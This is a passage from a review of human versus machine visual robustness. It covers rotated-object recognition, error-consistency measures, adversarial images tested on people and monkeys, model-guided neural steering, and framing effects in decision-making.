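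GPT-5.4 scored 51.6% overall, and its score rose from 38.4% on the faintest distortions to 72.9% on the strongest. The low score on faint distortions is a concern given the glass-blur result, because a model may lose accuracy on a picture without being able to identify what is wrong with it.

### Objects in unusual poses

Most of these tests distort the picture. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) instead rotated the object and kept the picture clear. They rendered 3D models of 51 objects, such as a guitar, a cannon and a canoe, on a plain background, both upright and at odd angles. The viewer had to choose between two names for each object, so guessing would score 50%.

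Half of the 24 participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds, and the other half saw it for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering noise followed each image. Everyone then saw the same images again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average to answer. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
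| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, while the vision-only networks lost more than 30 percentage points. The same five networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were tilted by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the renderings did not cause the drop.

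The choice of images did put the machines at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues selected the poses using another network, EfficientNet, which had misclassified nearly half of the rotated images they used. Networks tend to share weaknesses, so the others were likely to get these images wrong too. On the rotated images that EfficientNet had classified correctly, the five networks averaged 80.0%, but people with unlimited time were still nearly perfect. The human lead over these networks is therefore real, but smaller than in the headline figures.

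Gemini's score shows that a machine could already match people on this task in 2024. It is unknown why Gemini did so much better than the other models. Its training may have included more rotated objects, or even these same ones, since the 3D models were available online. Vision-language models also receive the two names with the picture and can use them to reinterpret it, as people can. A vision-only network scores every category on its fixed list, and the experimenters then compare its scores for the two named categories.

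### What the extra time does

When people saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds, they recognised them about as badly as the vision-only networks did. Short exposures, which researchers also use to bring out the effect of adversarial images on people, cut out part of the brain's normal processing. If people lose their robustness at short exposures, the missing processing is a candidate for the identifiable cause that premise 2 requires.

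Ollikka and colleagues consider three explanations for the benefit of extra time. The simplest is that the brain accumulates evidence. Coarse and fine details reach the visual cortex at different times, and each signal is noisy, so a longer look provides more information.

Another explanation is recurrence, in which signals loop back from later stages of the visual system to earlier ones. For roughly the first 80 milliseconds, information mostly flows forward, much as it does in a standard image-recognition network. The loops start after that, and the noise that follows the image probably interrupts them. This timing fits the rise from 69.8% to 88.4% between 40 and 150 milliseconds. Recurrence could also be how the brain accumulates evidence, so the two explanations may be compatible.

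The last explanation involves loops between the visual system and other brain regions, including those that move the eyes to another part of the object. These loops seem to begin at least 150 milliseconds after the first glance. They could help explain the final rise to 98.9%, but not the earlier jump.

People still recognised 90.2% of upright objects at 40 milliseconds, which makes it less likely that this was too short to see anything. The shorter viewing time mattered most when the view was odd. Consistent with this, Pierre Jolicoeur showed in 1985 that people take longer to name a sketch of an everyday object the further it is turned from upright.

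Still, the experiment doesn't show which process is responsible, because a shorter exposure reduces both the information that reaches the eye and the time to process it. The unlimited condition also differed in that the names were on the screen from the start, no noise followed the image, and people had already seen each image once. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier glimpse to have made little difference, since the task was so easy without a time limit, but they did not test this separately.

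Extra time also explains only part of human robustness. People had 2.5 seconds per image in LAION-C and still did much worse than machines on the shape and sticker distortions. More processing probably helps when the picture shows enough of the object to identify it but in an unfamiliar way, such as a canoe seen end-on, and helps much less when something covers most of the object.

It is an open question whether machines would also benefit from more time to process an image. A standard vision network performs a fixed number of steps, so a longer exposure does not help it. Ollikka and colleagues suggest adding recurrent loops like the brain's, which would be a clear case of copying its architecture. Many current models use extra computation on hard questions by writing out their reasoning before they answer, but this is not the same as re-examining the image. Goyal and colleagues compared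 five models with versions that reason first, and in four of the five pairs the reasoning version was worse at identifying distortions.

### Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

Error consistency, the measure of how far two observers' mistakes coincide, is written κ (kappa):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share on which this would happen if their errors were independent. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is

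p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose two observers are each 90% accurate and agree on 91% of items. Independent observers would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. That gives

κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5

On 1,000 items, each observer makes 100 mistakes. Independent observers would share about 10 of them, but these two share 55, halfway between 10 and the maximum of 100. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same items.

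Kappa can mislead when one observer is much more accurate than the other. If a person is right on 90% of items, a machine is right on 98%, and the person also fails on every item the machine gets wrong, they agree on 92% of items. Independent errors would produce 88.4% agreement, so κ is only about 0.31. That value looks modest even though the person could not correct any of the machine's mistakes.

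From this, Wolff and colleagues calculated that a model's consistency with people (κ) on the model-vs-human benchmark can be at most 0.67, and only if its accuracy is about 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible κ falls to 0, so a very accurate model can't have a high κ, whatever mistakes it still makes.

Real models are well below this ceiling, so the ceiling doesn't explain the whole difference between them and people. On the same benchmark, the average κ is 0.43 between people, 0.26 between people and the 22-billion-parameter transformer, and 0.28 between people and OpenCLIP, which was trained on web images and their captions. Li and colleagues found a similar range on LAION-C and concluded that newer models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

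In March 2026, Xu, Dickens and colleagues looked at this more closely in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, using the human answers from the 2021 benchmark. They grouped the distortions by how much each one reduced human accuracy, and left out those that left people guessing, because agreement between guesses means nothing. They also checked whether people and models chose the same wrong answer, which κ does not measure. Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Vision transformers were often more accurate than older convolutional networks, but their errors were less human-like under moderate distortion and more human-like under severe distortion. Models trained on images with text were the most consistently human-like, though all the models in the study were fairly old.

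Newer models give somewhat different results. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models in August 2026, including recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. In one task, naming objects from black silhouettes, ten people had averaged 71.9% accuracy. Of the 45 models, 34 beat that score, but only four were as consistent with people as people were with one another (an average κ of 0.49). All four were closed commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6.

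Across all 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was 0.38, so more accurate models have only a weak tendency to err more like people. The silhouette test had just 80 images, and κ between individual people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, which makes "as consistent as people" a loose standard. The test is still enough to show that a model can be more accurate than people and make human-like mistakes, which no model in Xu and colleagues' older set did.

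On objects in unusual poses, the vision-only networks' errors were more similar to each other than to those of people who saw the image for 40 milliseconds. All of these networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people recognised it. Most people failed on some jellyfish images that every network got right, possibly because a brief glimpse reveals a shape that would also fit a lampshade, but not the pattern on the animal's body. Ollikka and colleagues infer that networks rely more on detail and people more on overall structure, although they base this on a handful of examples.

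If detail is the difference, removing it should make a model's errors more like people's. Wolff and colleagues slightly blurred the benchmark's images before giving them to OpenCLIP, with no further training. Its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. Some pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When OpenCLIP chose one of those two objects, it chose the one matching the shape 96% of the time, up from 60% without blurring and the same as people. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, which is also the human average.

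The best amount of blur roughly matches what the human eye and early visual system filter out in a 200-millisecond glimpse. Blurring made the model more human-like but less accurate, because it removed information that people also lack.

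## Images optimised to mislead people and monkeys

Nobody designed the distortions in those comparisons to mislead people, so people's scores on them are weak evidence of how people would fare against an attacker. That is hard to test because an attack on a network follows the gradient, which is computed from the network's parameters, and no experimenter has the equivalent for a brain. Researchers therefore optimise a picture against one or more networks and then show it to people. Computer scientists call this a transfer attack, and it often works from one network to another.

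Transfer attacks can show that people are at least somewhat vulnerable to misleading images, but not that they are safe. When an image fails to mislead people, the networks used to design it may simply have been poor stand-ins for human vision.

### A glance at an altered picture

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues ran the first thorough experiment in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They optimised each picture against ten convolutional networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another viewer. They also put a "retinal layer" in front of the networks to blur each picture more towards its edges, as the eye does. This made the attack less likely to rely on detail that people could not see.

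The 38 participants chose between two labels for each picture: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten bursts of high-contrast noise lasting 20 milliseconds each. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. People can notice a change of that size, but the researchers judged that someone with unlimited time would still see the original animal or vegetable.

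Any added pattern can make a picture harder to recognise, so a rise in errors alone would not show that the attack had transferred. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned some of the patterns upside down before adding them, which kept them just as strong but stopped them lining up with the picture. Flipped patterns changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks not used to make the patterns, whereas upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also did worse with the upright patterns, but the effect was much smaller. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants scored lower with upright patterns than with flipped ones.

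In another condition, neither answer was right. Participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Alterations were limited to 40 brightness steps. People favoured the targeted label for all three pairs. If the pattern had only degraded the picture, they would have chosen that label half the time, so this is better evidence that the pattern carries information about the target. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically detectable in slow ones.

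Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people with plenty of time were not generally fooled. One is that feedback and lateral connections in the brain make people more robust when those connections have time to act, much as extra time helps people recognise rotated objects. If so, engineers would have a mechanism to copy. The other is that people remain highly vulnerable however long they look, but to images that attacks on standard networks do not find. In that case, people seemed safe only because nobody had built the right attack.

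### Can people guess the machine's answer?

Elsayed and colleagues tailored their pictures to human eyes, but Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used pictures that other researchers had made purely to fool machines. Some were abstract patterns that a network labelled "bagel" or "pinwheel". Participants saw a pattern with two labels and guessed which one the machine had assigned. They were right 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. When they had to choose among 48 labels, 88% still did better than chance. After eight such experiments on five sets of images, Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to a machine's mistakes.

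Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, a participant needed only two matches to beat chance. By the original scoring method, about 45% of participants guessing at random would have passed. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants in this task matched it on half or more.

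In new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues found that people's agreement with a network's label depended heavily on the other labels offered. When the other three labels were random, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of the patterns. When the other labels shared the pattern's obvious features, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the alternatives for a bright orange curve that the network called a volcano included "table lamp" and "lighter". The team also generated pictures resembling television static that networks classified confidently, but people did no better than chance on any of them.

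The reanalysis is convincing about the size of the effect. A few patterns resembled their labels, but for many others people seem to have used colour or curvature to rule out bad options. A human supervisor who relied on intuition would therefore miss many of a machine's mistakes.

Zhou and Firestone also made a distinction that does not depend on those numbers. A cloud can look *like* a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A person can report both facts, but a standard image classifier must pick the best-fitting label from its list. They suggested that some seemingly bizarre machine errors come from this restriction. They also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but thought this might be due to the limits of human eyesight rather than how people categorise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that limited eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because other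 attacks fool networks with changes that people plainly see and ignore, such as a new colour or pose.

### Smaller changes and unlimited time

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) continued the 2018 work with several of the same researchers. Its first experiment appears to use the 2018 data, since the numbers of participants match exactly. In that experiment, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with upright patterns than with flipped ones.

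Another 50 participants did the cat-and-dog task with no time limit. They misclassified 13.5% of pictures with upright patterns and 8.9% of those with flipped patterns, so unlimited time did not completely remove the effect. But the upright patterns may simply have obscured the parts of the animal that distinguish a cat from a dog.

The main experiments were designed to avoid both this problem and the need for large changes. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Each pixel value could change by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Because both versions came from the same photograph, its obvious content could not decide the answer. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments, which had different weaknesses:

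- The photograph showed a cat, and the attack made one version more cat-like to the networks and the other less. People might have preferred the first version only because it looked sharper.
- The photograph showed something else. One version had a pattern aimed at "cat", and the other had the same pattern flipped left to right. People might have picked whichever version looked more distorted, although a control experiment suggested that they did not.
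- One version had a pattern aimed at "cat" and the other a pattern aimed at "truck". Participants judged which was more cat-like in some blocks and which was more truck-like in others. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not just choosing the sharper or more distorted version. But it is unclear how people interpret a question such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

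Across the four sizes of change, people agreed with the networks about 53% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the third experiment, the figure was 52% with a limit of 2 steps. A network that had not been used to make the pictures gave the attack's intended answer 85.3% of the time.

The human effect is therefore real but very small. Veerabadran and colleagues note that a weak influence on each person could still be reliable across a large population. Like Elsayed and colleagues, they worry that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the face seem more trustworthy. Neither team tested this, and people's slight tendency to judge one picture of an omelette more cat-like than another is poor evidence that altering a face would change how much people trust it.

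In a further experiment, people found pictures made with a vision transformer more convincing than those made with a convolutional network, even though convolutional networks borrow more from the visual cortex. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and machines share a sensitivity to these pictures mainly because of the statistics of natural images, which are also the likely source of MotionNet's illusions. If so, a machine can share this human weakness without having a brain-like design.

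### Networks that resist attack make better guides

These attacks all used mostly ordinary networks, which are easily fooled by patterns that people ignore. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) instead used adversarially trained networks in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, and the effect on people was far larger.

They started with photographs from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. A "guide" network then determined how to change each photograph. In the disruption experiment, the aim was to move the guide's answer away from the correct category. The change δ to image x grew in small steps:

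δₖ₊₁ = Proj_ε(δₖ + η · ∇L(f(x + δₖ), y))

Here f is the guide network, y the correct category, ∇L the gradient of the guide's error L, and η the size of each step. Proj_ε scales the change back whenever it exceeds the budget ε. In the steering experiment, y was a chosen wrong category and the steps went in the opposite direction, to raise the guide's confidence in that category.

The study recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no noise afterwards, and participants then had unlimited time to choose among nine buttons. The main results come from pictures altered within an L2 budget of 30, and random changes of that size hardly affect people's ability to recognise objects.

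With the best guide, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. Someone guessing at random among nine buttons would miss that category 89% of the time, so the attack might only have made the pictures unrecognisable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test that adds a "cannot tell" button, because a forced choice mixes real recognition with lucky guesses.

The effect was much stronger when images were optimised to steer people towards a particular category. People chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The attack also worked on photographs from the internet and social media (55%) and on pure noise (70%). Some pictures combined features of two categories, such as frog and bird, well enough for people to recognise both.

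Ordinary guide networks produced no steering and only very weak disruption. The benefit of adversarial training depended on the training budget. A guide trained with a budget of 3 worked better than one trained with a budget of 1, but raising the budget to 10 brought no further gain. One explanation comes from the theory of robust and non-robust features. If adversarial training stops a network from relying on patterns that people ignore, an attack on it has to change features that people use.

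*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) provides related evidence from models of human brain regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. Small targeted changes to a picture revealed brain-like directions of response in models based on adversarially trained networks, but not in those based on standard ones. The models were fitted to existing brain scans, so it remains unknown whether the altered pictures would have the same effect in a real brain. Reznik and colleagues found that adversarial training does not guarantee human-like categories.

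The wormholes study also weakens the idea that extra viewing time protects people. The disruption was about the same whether people saw the pictures for 100 or 800 milliseconds. If feedback in the brain were enough to correct such errors, the longer exposure should have helped. This favours the second of Elsayed and colleagues' two explanations, that people had seemed safe only because earlier attacks were the wrong kind to fool them. But viewing time was still limited, and looking longer would not help if the altered picture really did resemble something else.

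People still did better than the machines. The attack had to change the picture about twice as much to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second network of the guide's type. That gap probably overstates the human advantage, because the second network resembled the guide much more closely than a brain does. A guide that modelled human vision better might fool people with smaller changes. Whether the evidence shows that people are robust where current AI is not therefore depends on which AI they are compared with. People are far more robust than ordinary image classifiers but, on this test, only moderately more robust than classifiers trained to resist attack.

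### The budgets on one scale

It is hard to compare these experiments directly because some limit the change to each pixel value while others limit the total. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one for each pixel's red, green and blue. If a change with L2 size ε is spread evenly over n values, which run from 0 to 1, each value changes by

ε / √n

Dividing an L2 budget by about 388, the square root of the number of values in the image (150,528), converts it to a change per value. A budget of 30 is therefore about 0.077 per value, or 20 of 255 brightness steps, and the best guide's training budget of 3 is about 2 steps. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) used the reverse conversion to put Elsayed and colleagues' 32 steps at an L2 distance of 48.7.

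| Change | L2 size in a 224 × 224 picture | Typical change per value, in steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest used on monkey neurons by Guo and colleagues | 1 | 0.7 |
| Smallest used on people by Veerabadran and colleagues | 3 | 2 |
| Upper end of typical attack studies, according to Gaziv and colleagues | 3 | 2 |
| Largest used on monkey neurons by Guo and colleagues | 10 | 7 |
| Largest in the untimed pairs of Veerabadran and colleagues | 24 | 16 |
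| Budget for steering people in the 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues | 30 | 20 |
| Main experiment by Elsayed and colleagues | 49 | 32 |
| Typical difference between two unrelated photographs | 130 | 85 |

For the experiments that limited each value separately, the totals in the table are calculated as if every value changed by the maximum, so the real totals may be lower. An L2 budget also lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest unchanged.

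Guo and colleagues cite the objection that, above an L2 distance of about 20, an attacker can fool people without any model of vision by pasting in a small picture of the target. A rough calculation supports this. Replacing a fraction p of a photograph with part of an unrelated one changes it by an L2 distance of about 130 × √p. A limit of 30 therefore allows an attacker to replace about 5% of the area, or a patch of roughly 52 by 52 pixels, which is large enough for a recognisable cat's face.

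In their 2023 study, Gaziv and colleagues included a comparison without optimisation, in which they blended each photograph with one from the target category until the change used up the budget. At a budget of 30, this takes the picture about 23% of the way to the other photograph, so the target is only faintly visible. Blending had no effect on people's answers at budgets up to 30. People chose the target 10% of the time once the budget reached 47, while optimisation with the best guide needed only 9. Optimisation clearly uses the budget better than blending, but a pasted object would have been a tougher comparison.

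The table also shows that people and machines usually face attacks of very different sizes. A typical attack on a network changes each value by at most 2 steps. At that size, the largest effect on people in these experiments was a shift from 50% to 52% in a choice between two nearly identical pictures, and dramatic effects begin only when people can see the changes.

### When is a viewer wrong?

If someone alters a photograph of a dog so that people see a cat, whether those people have made an error depends on what counts as the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, not as one on which a machine disagrees with people. The second definition would always treat human judgement as correct, so no picture could count as fooling everybody.

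The correct label for an altered photograph is hard to define independently of human opinion, because the photograph no longer shows a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues treat the original label as correct and assume that their changes are too small to alter the true category. They support this by noting that people with unlimited time generally still give the original label. By that standard, people who gave a different label after seeing a picture for 63 milliseconds made a mistake.

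By this standard, choosing one omelette over the other in Veerabadran and colleagues' pairs is not an error, because neither is a cat. When people classified the altered pictures one at a time, they made relatively few errors, even with a limit of 16 steps. The pictures that steered people's answers 60% of the time are harder to judge. If people would still see a cat after studying such a picture for a minute, it may have become a picture of a cat.

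Attacks aimed only at machines can also change an image so that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues judged this to be true of 727 CIFAR-10 images. A person who rejects such a label may be describing the picture correctly, and a network that gives the same answer should not be marked wrong either. A fair comparison would drop such images for both people and machines, or count them as errors for both.

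A person can describe an image correctly and still form a false belief. If a photograph of a dog has been altered to look like a cat, a guard who sees a cat has described the picture correctly but is wrong about what was in front of the camera. For safety, this matters as much as a perceptual mistake, because an attacker may only care what the guard does next. The remedy is different, though, because checking where the photograph came from might help the guard, while better vision would not.

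Experiments could separate these cases by letting people look as long as they like, giving them a "cannot tell" option, and asking separately what the picture looks like and what the original photograph showed. This would make Zhou and Firestone's distinction measurable. Someone who answers that a picture looks like a cat but was probably a photograph of a dog has noticed the attack, which is a form of graceful failure that a single forced choice cannot record.

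### Attacks on single sites in a monkey's brain

Guo and colleagues tested the brain more directly, using electrodes implanted in a macaque to record from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the primate brain's object-recognition pathway. Each of the 21 recording sites picked up the activity of neurons around one electrode. The researchers measured how much a small change to a picture could alter each site's response.

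For site i, let rᵢ(x) be the response to picture x. Its sensitivity at budget ε is

sᵢ(x, ε) = max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)|

This is the largest change in response that any permitted change δ can cause. Guo and colleagues average it over many pictures and divide by σᵢ, which is how much the site's response normally varies from one unaltered picture to another:

s̃ᵢ(ε) = E[sᵢ(x, ε)] / σᵢ

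A value of 1 means the attack moves the response by as much as the site's ordinary variation. Because the measure has no units, it also works for artificial neurons.

To find good attacks, the team fitted an adversarially trained network to the monkey's responses and optimised pictures against it. They showed the monkey these pictures, used the new recordings to improve the network, and repeated the process over six days. At a budget of 1, the last day's attacks moved the monkey's responses 2.7 times as far as the second day's attacks did.

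The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, which fits the usual belief that primate vision is more robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The comparison is also biased in the monkey's favour, because the attacks on the networks used full knowledge of their parameters and kept the best of 100 attempts, while those on the monkey relied on an imperfect model of its brain. The measured sensitivity of the IT sites is therefore a lower bound.

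Neurons in IT cortex often respond much more to some categories than to others, but tiny changes to a picture could overcome these preferences. On average, a budget of 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. At a budget of 10, such pictures drove the sites to about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their favourite categories, although the pictures usually did not look like those categories to a human viewer. At a budget of 1, people judging whether an altered picture differed from the original were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

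The experiment doesn't show that the monkey saw the pictures wrongly, because the monkey only had to keep its eyes still and never had to identify them. The attack also changed the picture differently for each site, so it showed that each site's response could be shifted, but not that a single picture could shift thousands of neurons in a way that changes a decision. If a later brain area averages 100 sites equally, shifting one site's response by its normal variation shifts the average by only a hundredth of that amount, whereas shifting all 100 in the same direction would shift the average by the full amount.

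Guo and colleagues call the contrast between sensitive neurons and apparently stable perception a paradox. They suggest that either primate perception is less robust than it seems, or some unknown mechanism corrects the errors, across many IT neurons or in a later area. The 2023 study on people, which came partly from the same laboratory, supports the first explanation at large budgets. But its best guide needed a budget of 9 just to make people choose the target 10% of the time, and by about that budget single sites already responded more strongly to the altered images than to their favourite categories. This suggests that some correction happens when changes are small. If so, robustness may depend on how the brain reads out many neurons, and a machine that copied the behaviour of single neurons would not reproduce it.

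Veerabadran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers used a model of face-selective neurons to alter pictures towards a target category. The alterations shifted both monkeys' and people's judgements as predicted. However, they measured 21.4 to 43 in L2 norm, which Guo and colleagues call clearly visible.

### Steering groups of neurons

The main advance since then has been the move from controlling single sites to controlling small groups. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to push about ten IT sites at a time into a chosen pattern of activity. On the first day, they recorded a monkey's responses to ordinary pictures and fitted an adversarially trained network to them. Overnight, they used the network to design small changes to new pictures. On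 the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered versions.

Over six experiments in three monkeys, the researchers tested about 60 target patterns. The typical shift towards the target was 2.7 standard deviations of normal activity, which is large given that about four standard deviations cover nearly the whole normal range. The intended shift was 2.6 times as large as the unintended one on single pictures, and 4.9 times as large when the researchers averaged over pictures, because the side effects partly cancelled out. They could also produce a recognisable MIT logo in the recorded activity, one column at a time.

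The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. Each picture needed its own change, because the network predicted that one fixed change would have no net effect across pictures. The method also worked on sequences of pictures that imitated natural eye movements, but only because the researchers had prepared every picture in advance. They suggest that augmented-reality glasses might one day make such changes fast enough for ordinary viewing.

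The study did not test whether the monkeys' perception or behaviour changed. The researchers think that many states of IT cortex may correspond to much the same perception, which would explain how a barely visible change in the picture could strongly change activity. They also caution that IT cortex has about 10 million neurons, so control over ten sites may not extend to the whole area. *MindPilot* (2026) describes a similar loop for people, using responses modelled on EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. EEG needs no implants, but it measures the combined activity of many neurons rather than individual sites.

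*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) measured behaviour, but used electric current rather than altered pictures to change it. A network predicted which combinations of IT stimulation site and on-screen pictures would bias a monkey's choice between two alternatives. In the first experiment, predicted and observed shifts were correlated in both monkeys (0.58 and 0.53), but the stimulation did not reliably bias their choices overall. Only one monkey took part in the second experiment because the signal from the other's implant had deteriorated. Its choices shifted in the intended direction, but the predictions no longer tracked the size of the shift (a correlation of 0.09). The link from predicted neural changes to behaviour is therefore still weak, even when researchers can stimulate the brain directly.

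*Perceptography of face neurons* (Shahbazi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that optimises distorted pictures until a monkey finds it hard to tell them apart from the effect of stimulating its cortex. The resulting picture gives people an idea of what the monkey perceived during stimulation, which recordings alone cannot provide.

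## Framing effects and steered choices in the laboratory

Framing experiments describe the same outcomes in different words. A person who prefers A to B under one description and B to A under an equivalent one can't be right both times, so researchers can detect an error without knowing which option is better. This largely avoids a problem with altered-image experiments, where researchers have to decide what the right answer is.

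### The disease problem

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read about lives saved:

- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 people and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

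The other group read about deaths:

- Under programme A, 400 people die.
- Under programme B, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 people die.

Both versions describe the same programmes, and each programme saves 200 people on average. Yet 72% of the first group chose the sure option, compared with 22% of the second. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half the participants would have answered differently with the other wording.

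Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. "Saved" sets the reference point at everyone dying, so survivors count as gains. "Die" sets it at everyone living, so deaths count as losses. A common version of the theory gives an outcome x the value

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 · |x|^0.88 for losses

Multiplying each value by its probability gives the following results.

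| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 92.8 | Sure option |
| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −438.5 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −417.7 | Gamble |

The preference reverses because the exponent, 0.88, is below 1, so each additional life matters a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people is therefore worth less than three times as much as saving 200, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths are less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a gamble with a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is better than 400 certain deaths.

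The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. It does not cause the reversal because it multiplies both options in the deaths version equally, so an agent could drop loss aversion and still reverse its choice. An agent could also keep the whole curve and choose consistently if it always counted from the same reference point, such as the number of survivors.

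These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how people value lives, since the 0.88 and the 2.25 come from later experiments with money. The calculation also weights each outcome by its actual probability. In the full theory, people underweight a probability such as two-thirds, which makes the gamble look even better in the deaths version.

### How well the effect holds up

The framing effect in the disease problem has replicated well, unlike some of psychology's other famous results. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the disease problem was among the ten that replicated consistently. Across the 13 effects, results differed little between the US and other countries, or between the laboratory and online, though most of the countries were fairly Western. FORRT's *The Framing of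 Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists four replications of studies from the 1981 paper, all successful. One of them found the effect with both real and invented diseases.

Prospect theory, the underlying theory, has also held up. IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) describes a study that repeated the theory's original 1970s questions with more than 4,000 people in 19 countries. They answered nearly every question as the original participants had.

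However, the typical framing effect is much smaller than the 1981 result. In older meta-analyses, the average d (the difference between two groups in standard deviations) is about 0.31, roughly the difference between 57% and 43% of people choosing an option. By the same conversion, the 1981 result of 72% and 22% gives a d of about 1.2.

Many Labs 2, a large replication project, tested another problem from the 1981 paper. Participants imagined buying a cheap item and an expensive one, and were told that a branch 20 minutes away sold one of them for a few dollars less. In 1981, 68% would make the trip when the discount was on the cheap item, and 29% when the same discount was on the expensive one. In the replication, with 7,228 people, the figures were 49% and 32%. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, pooled the project's 55 estimates and found an average of 0.44 on a scale almost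 identical to d, with no sign of publication bias.

Results on framing in conversation are more mixed. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had a chatbot give framing problems to 548 people. Beforehand, some answered easy questions about their tastes, while others compared a chain of options, each defined by reference to earlier ones, and had to remember the details. Pilli and Nallur measured effects with Cohen's h, which compares two percentages. An h of 0.2 is about the difference between 45% and 55%.

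On a problem modelled on the disease problem, the effect was 0.73 after the demanding conversation and 0.21 after the easy one, which was too small to distinguish from chance. An appeal to sustainability in a choice between public transport and driving showed a similar pattern (0.57 and 0.23). Giving the distance to a restaurant in minutes instead of miles had no clear effect after either conversation.

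Pilli and Nallur conclude that mental load makes people more susceptible to framing. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 548 people were split into 12 groups of about 46, and by a rough calculation the gap between 0.21 and 0.73 falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The transport problem also doesn't test framing alone, because one version included information about sustainability that the other left out, and it isn't inconsistent to choose differently after learning a relevant fact.

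Some other well-known effects did not replicate. Klein and colleagues found no sign that glimpsing an American flag makes people more conservative, or that a faint picture of banknotes makes them more supportive of the existing social system. In an earlier experiment with 27 people, those who copied out a story of wrongdoing found cleaning products more desirable. Many Labs 2 repeated this with 7,001 people and found an effect of zero.

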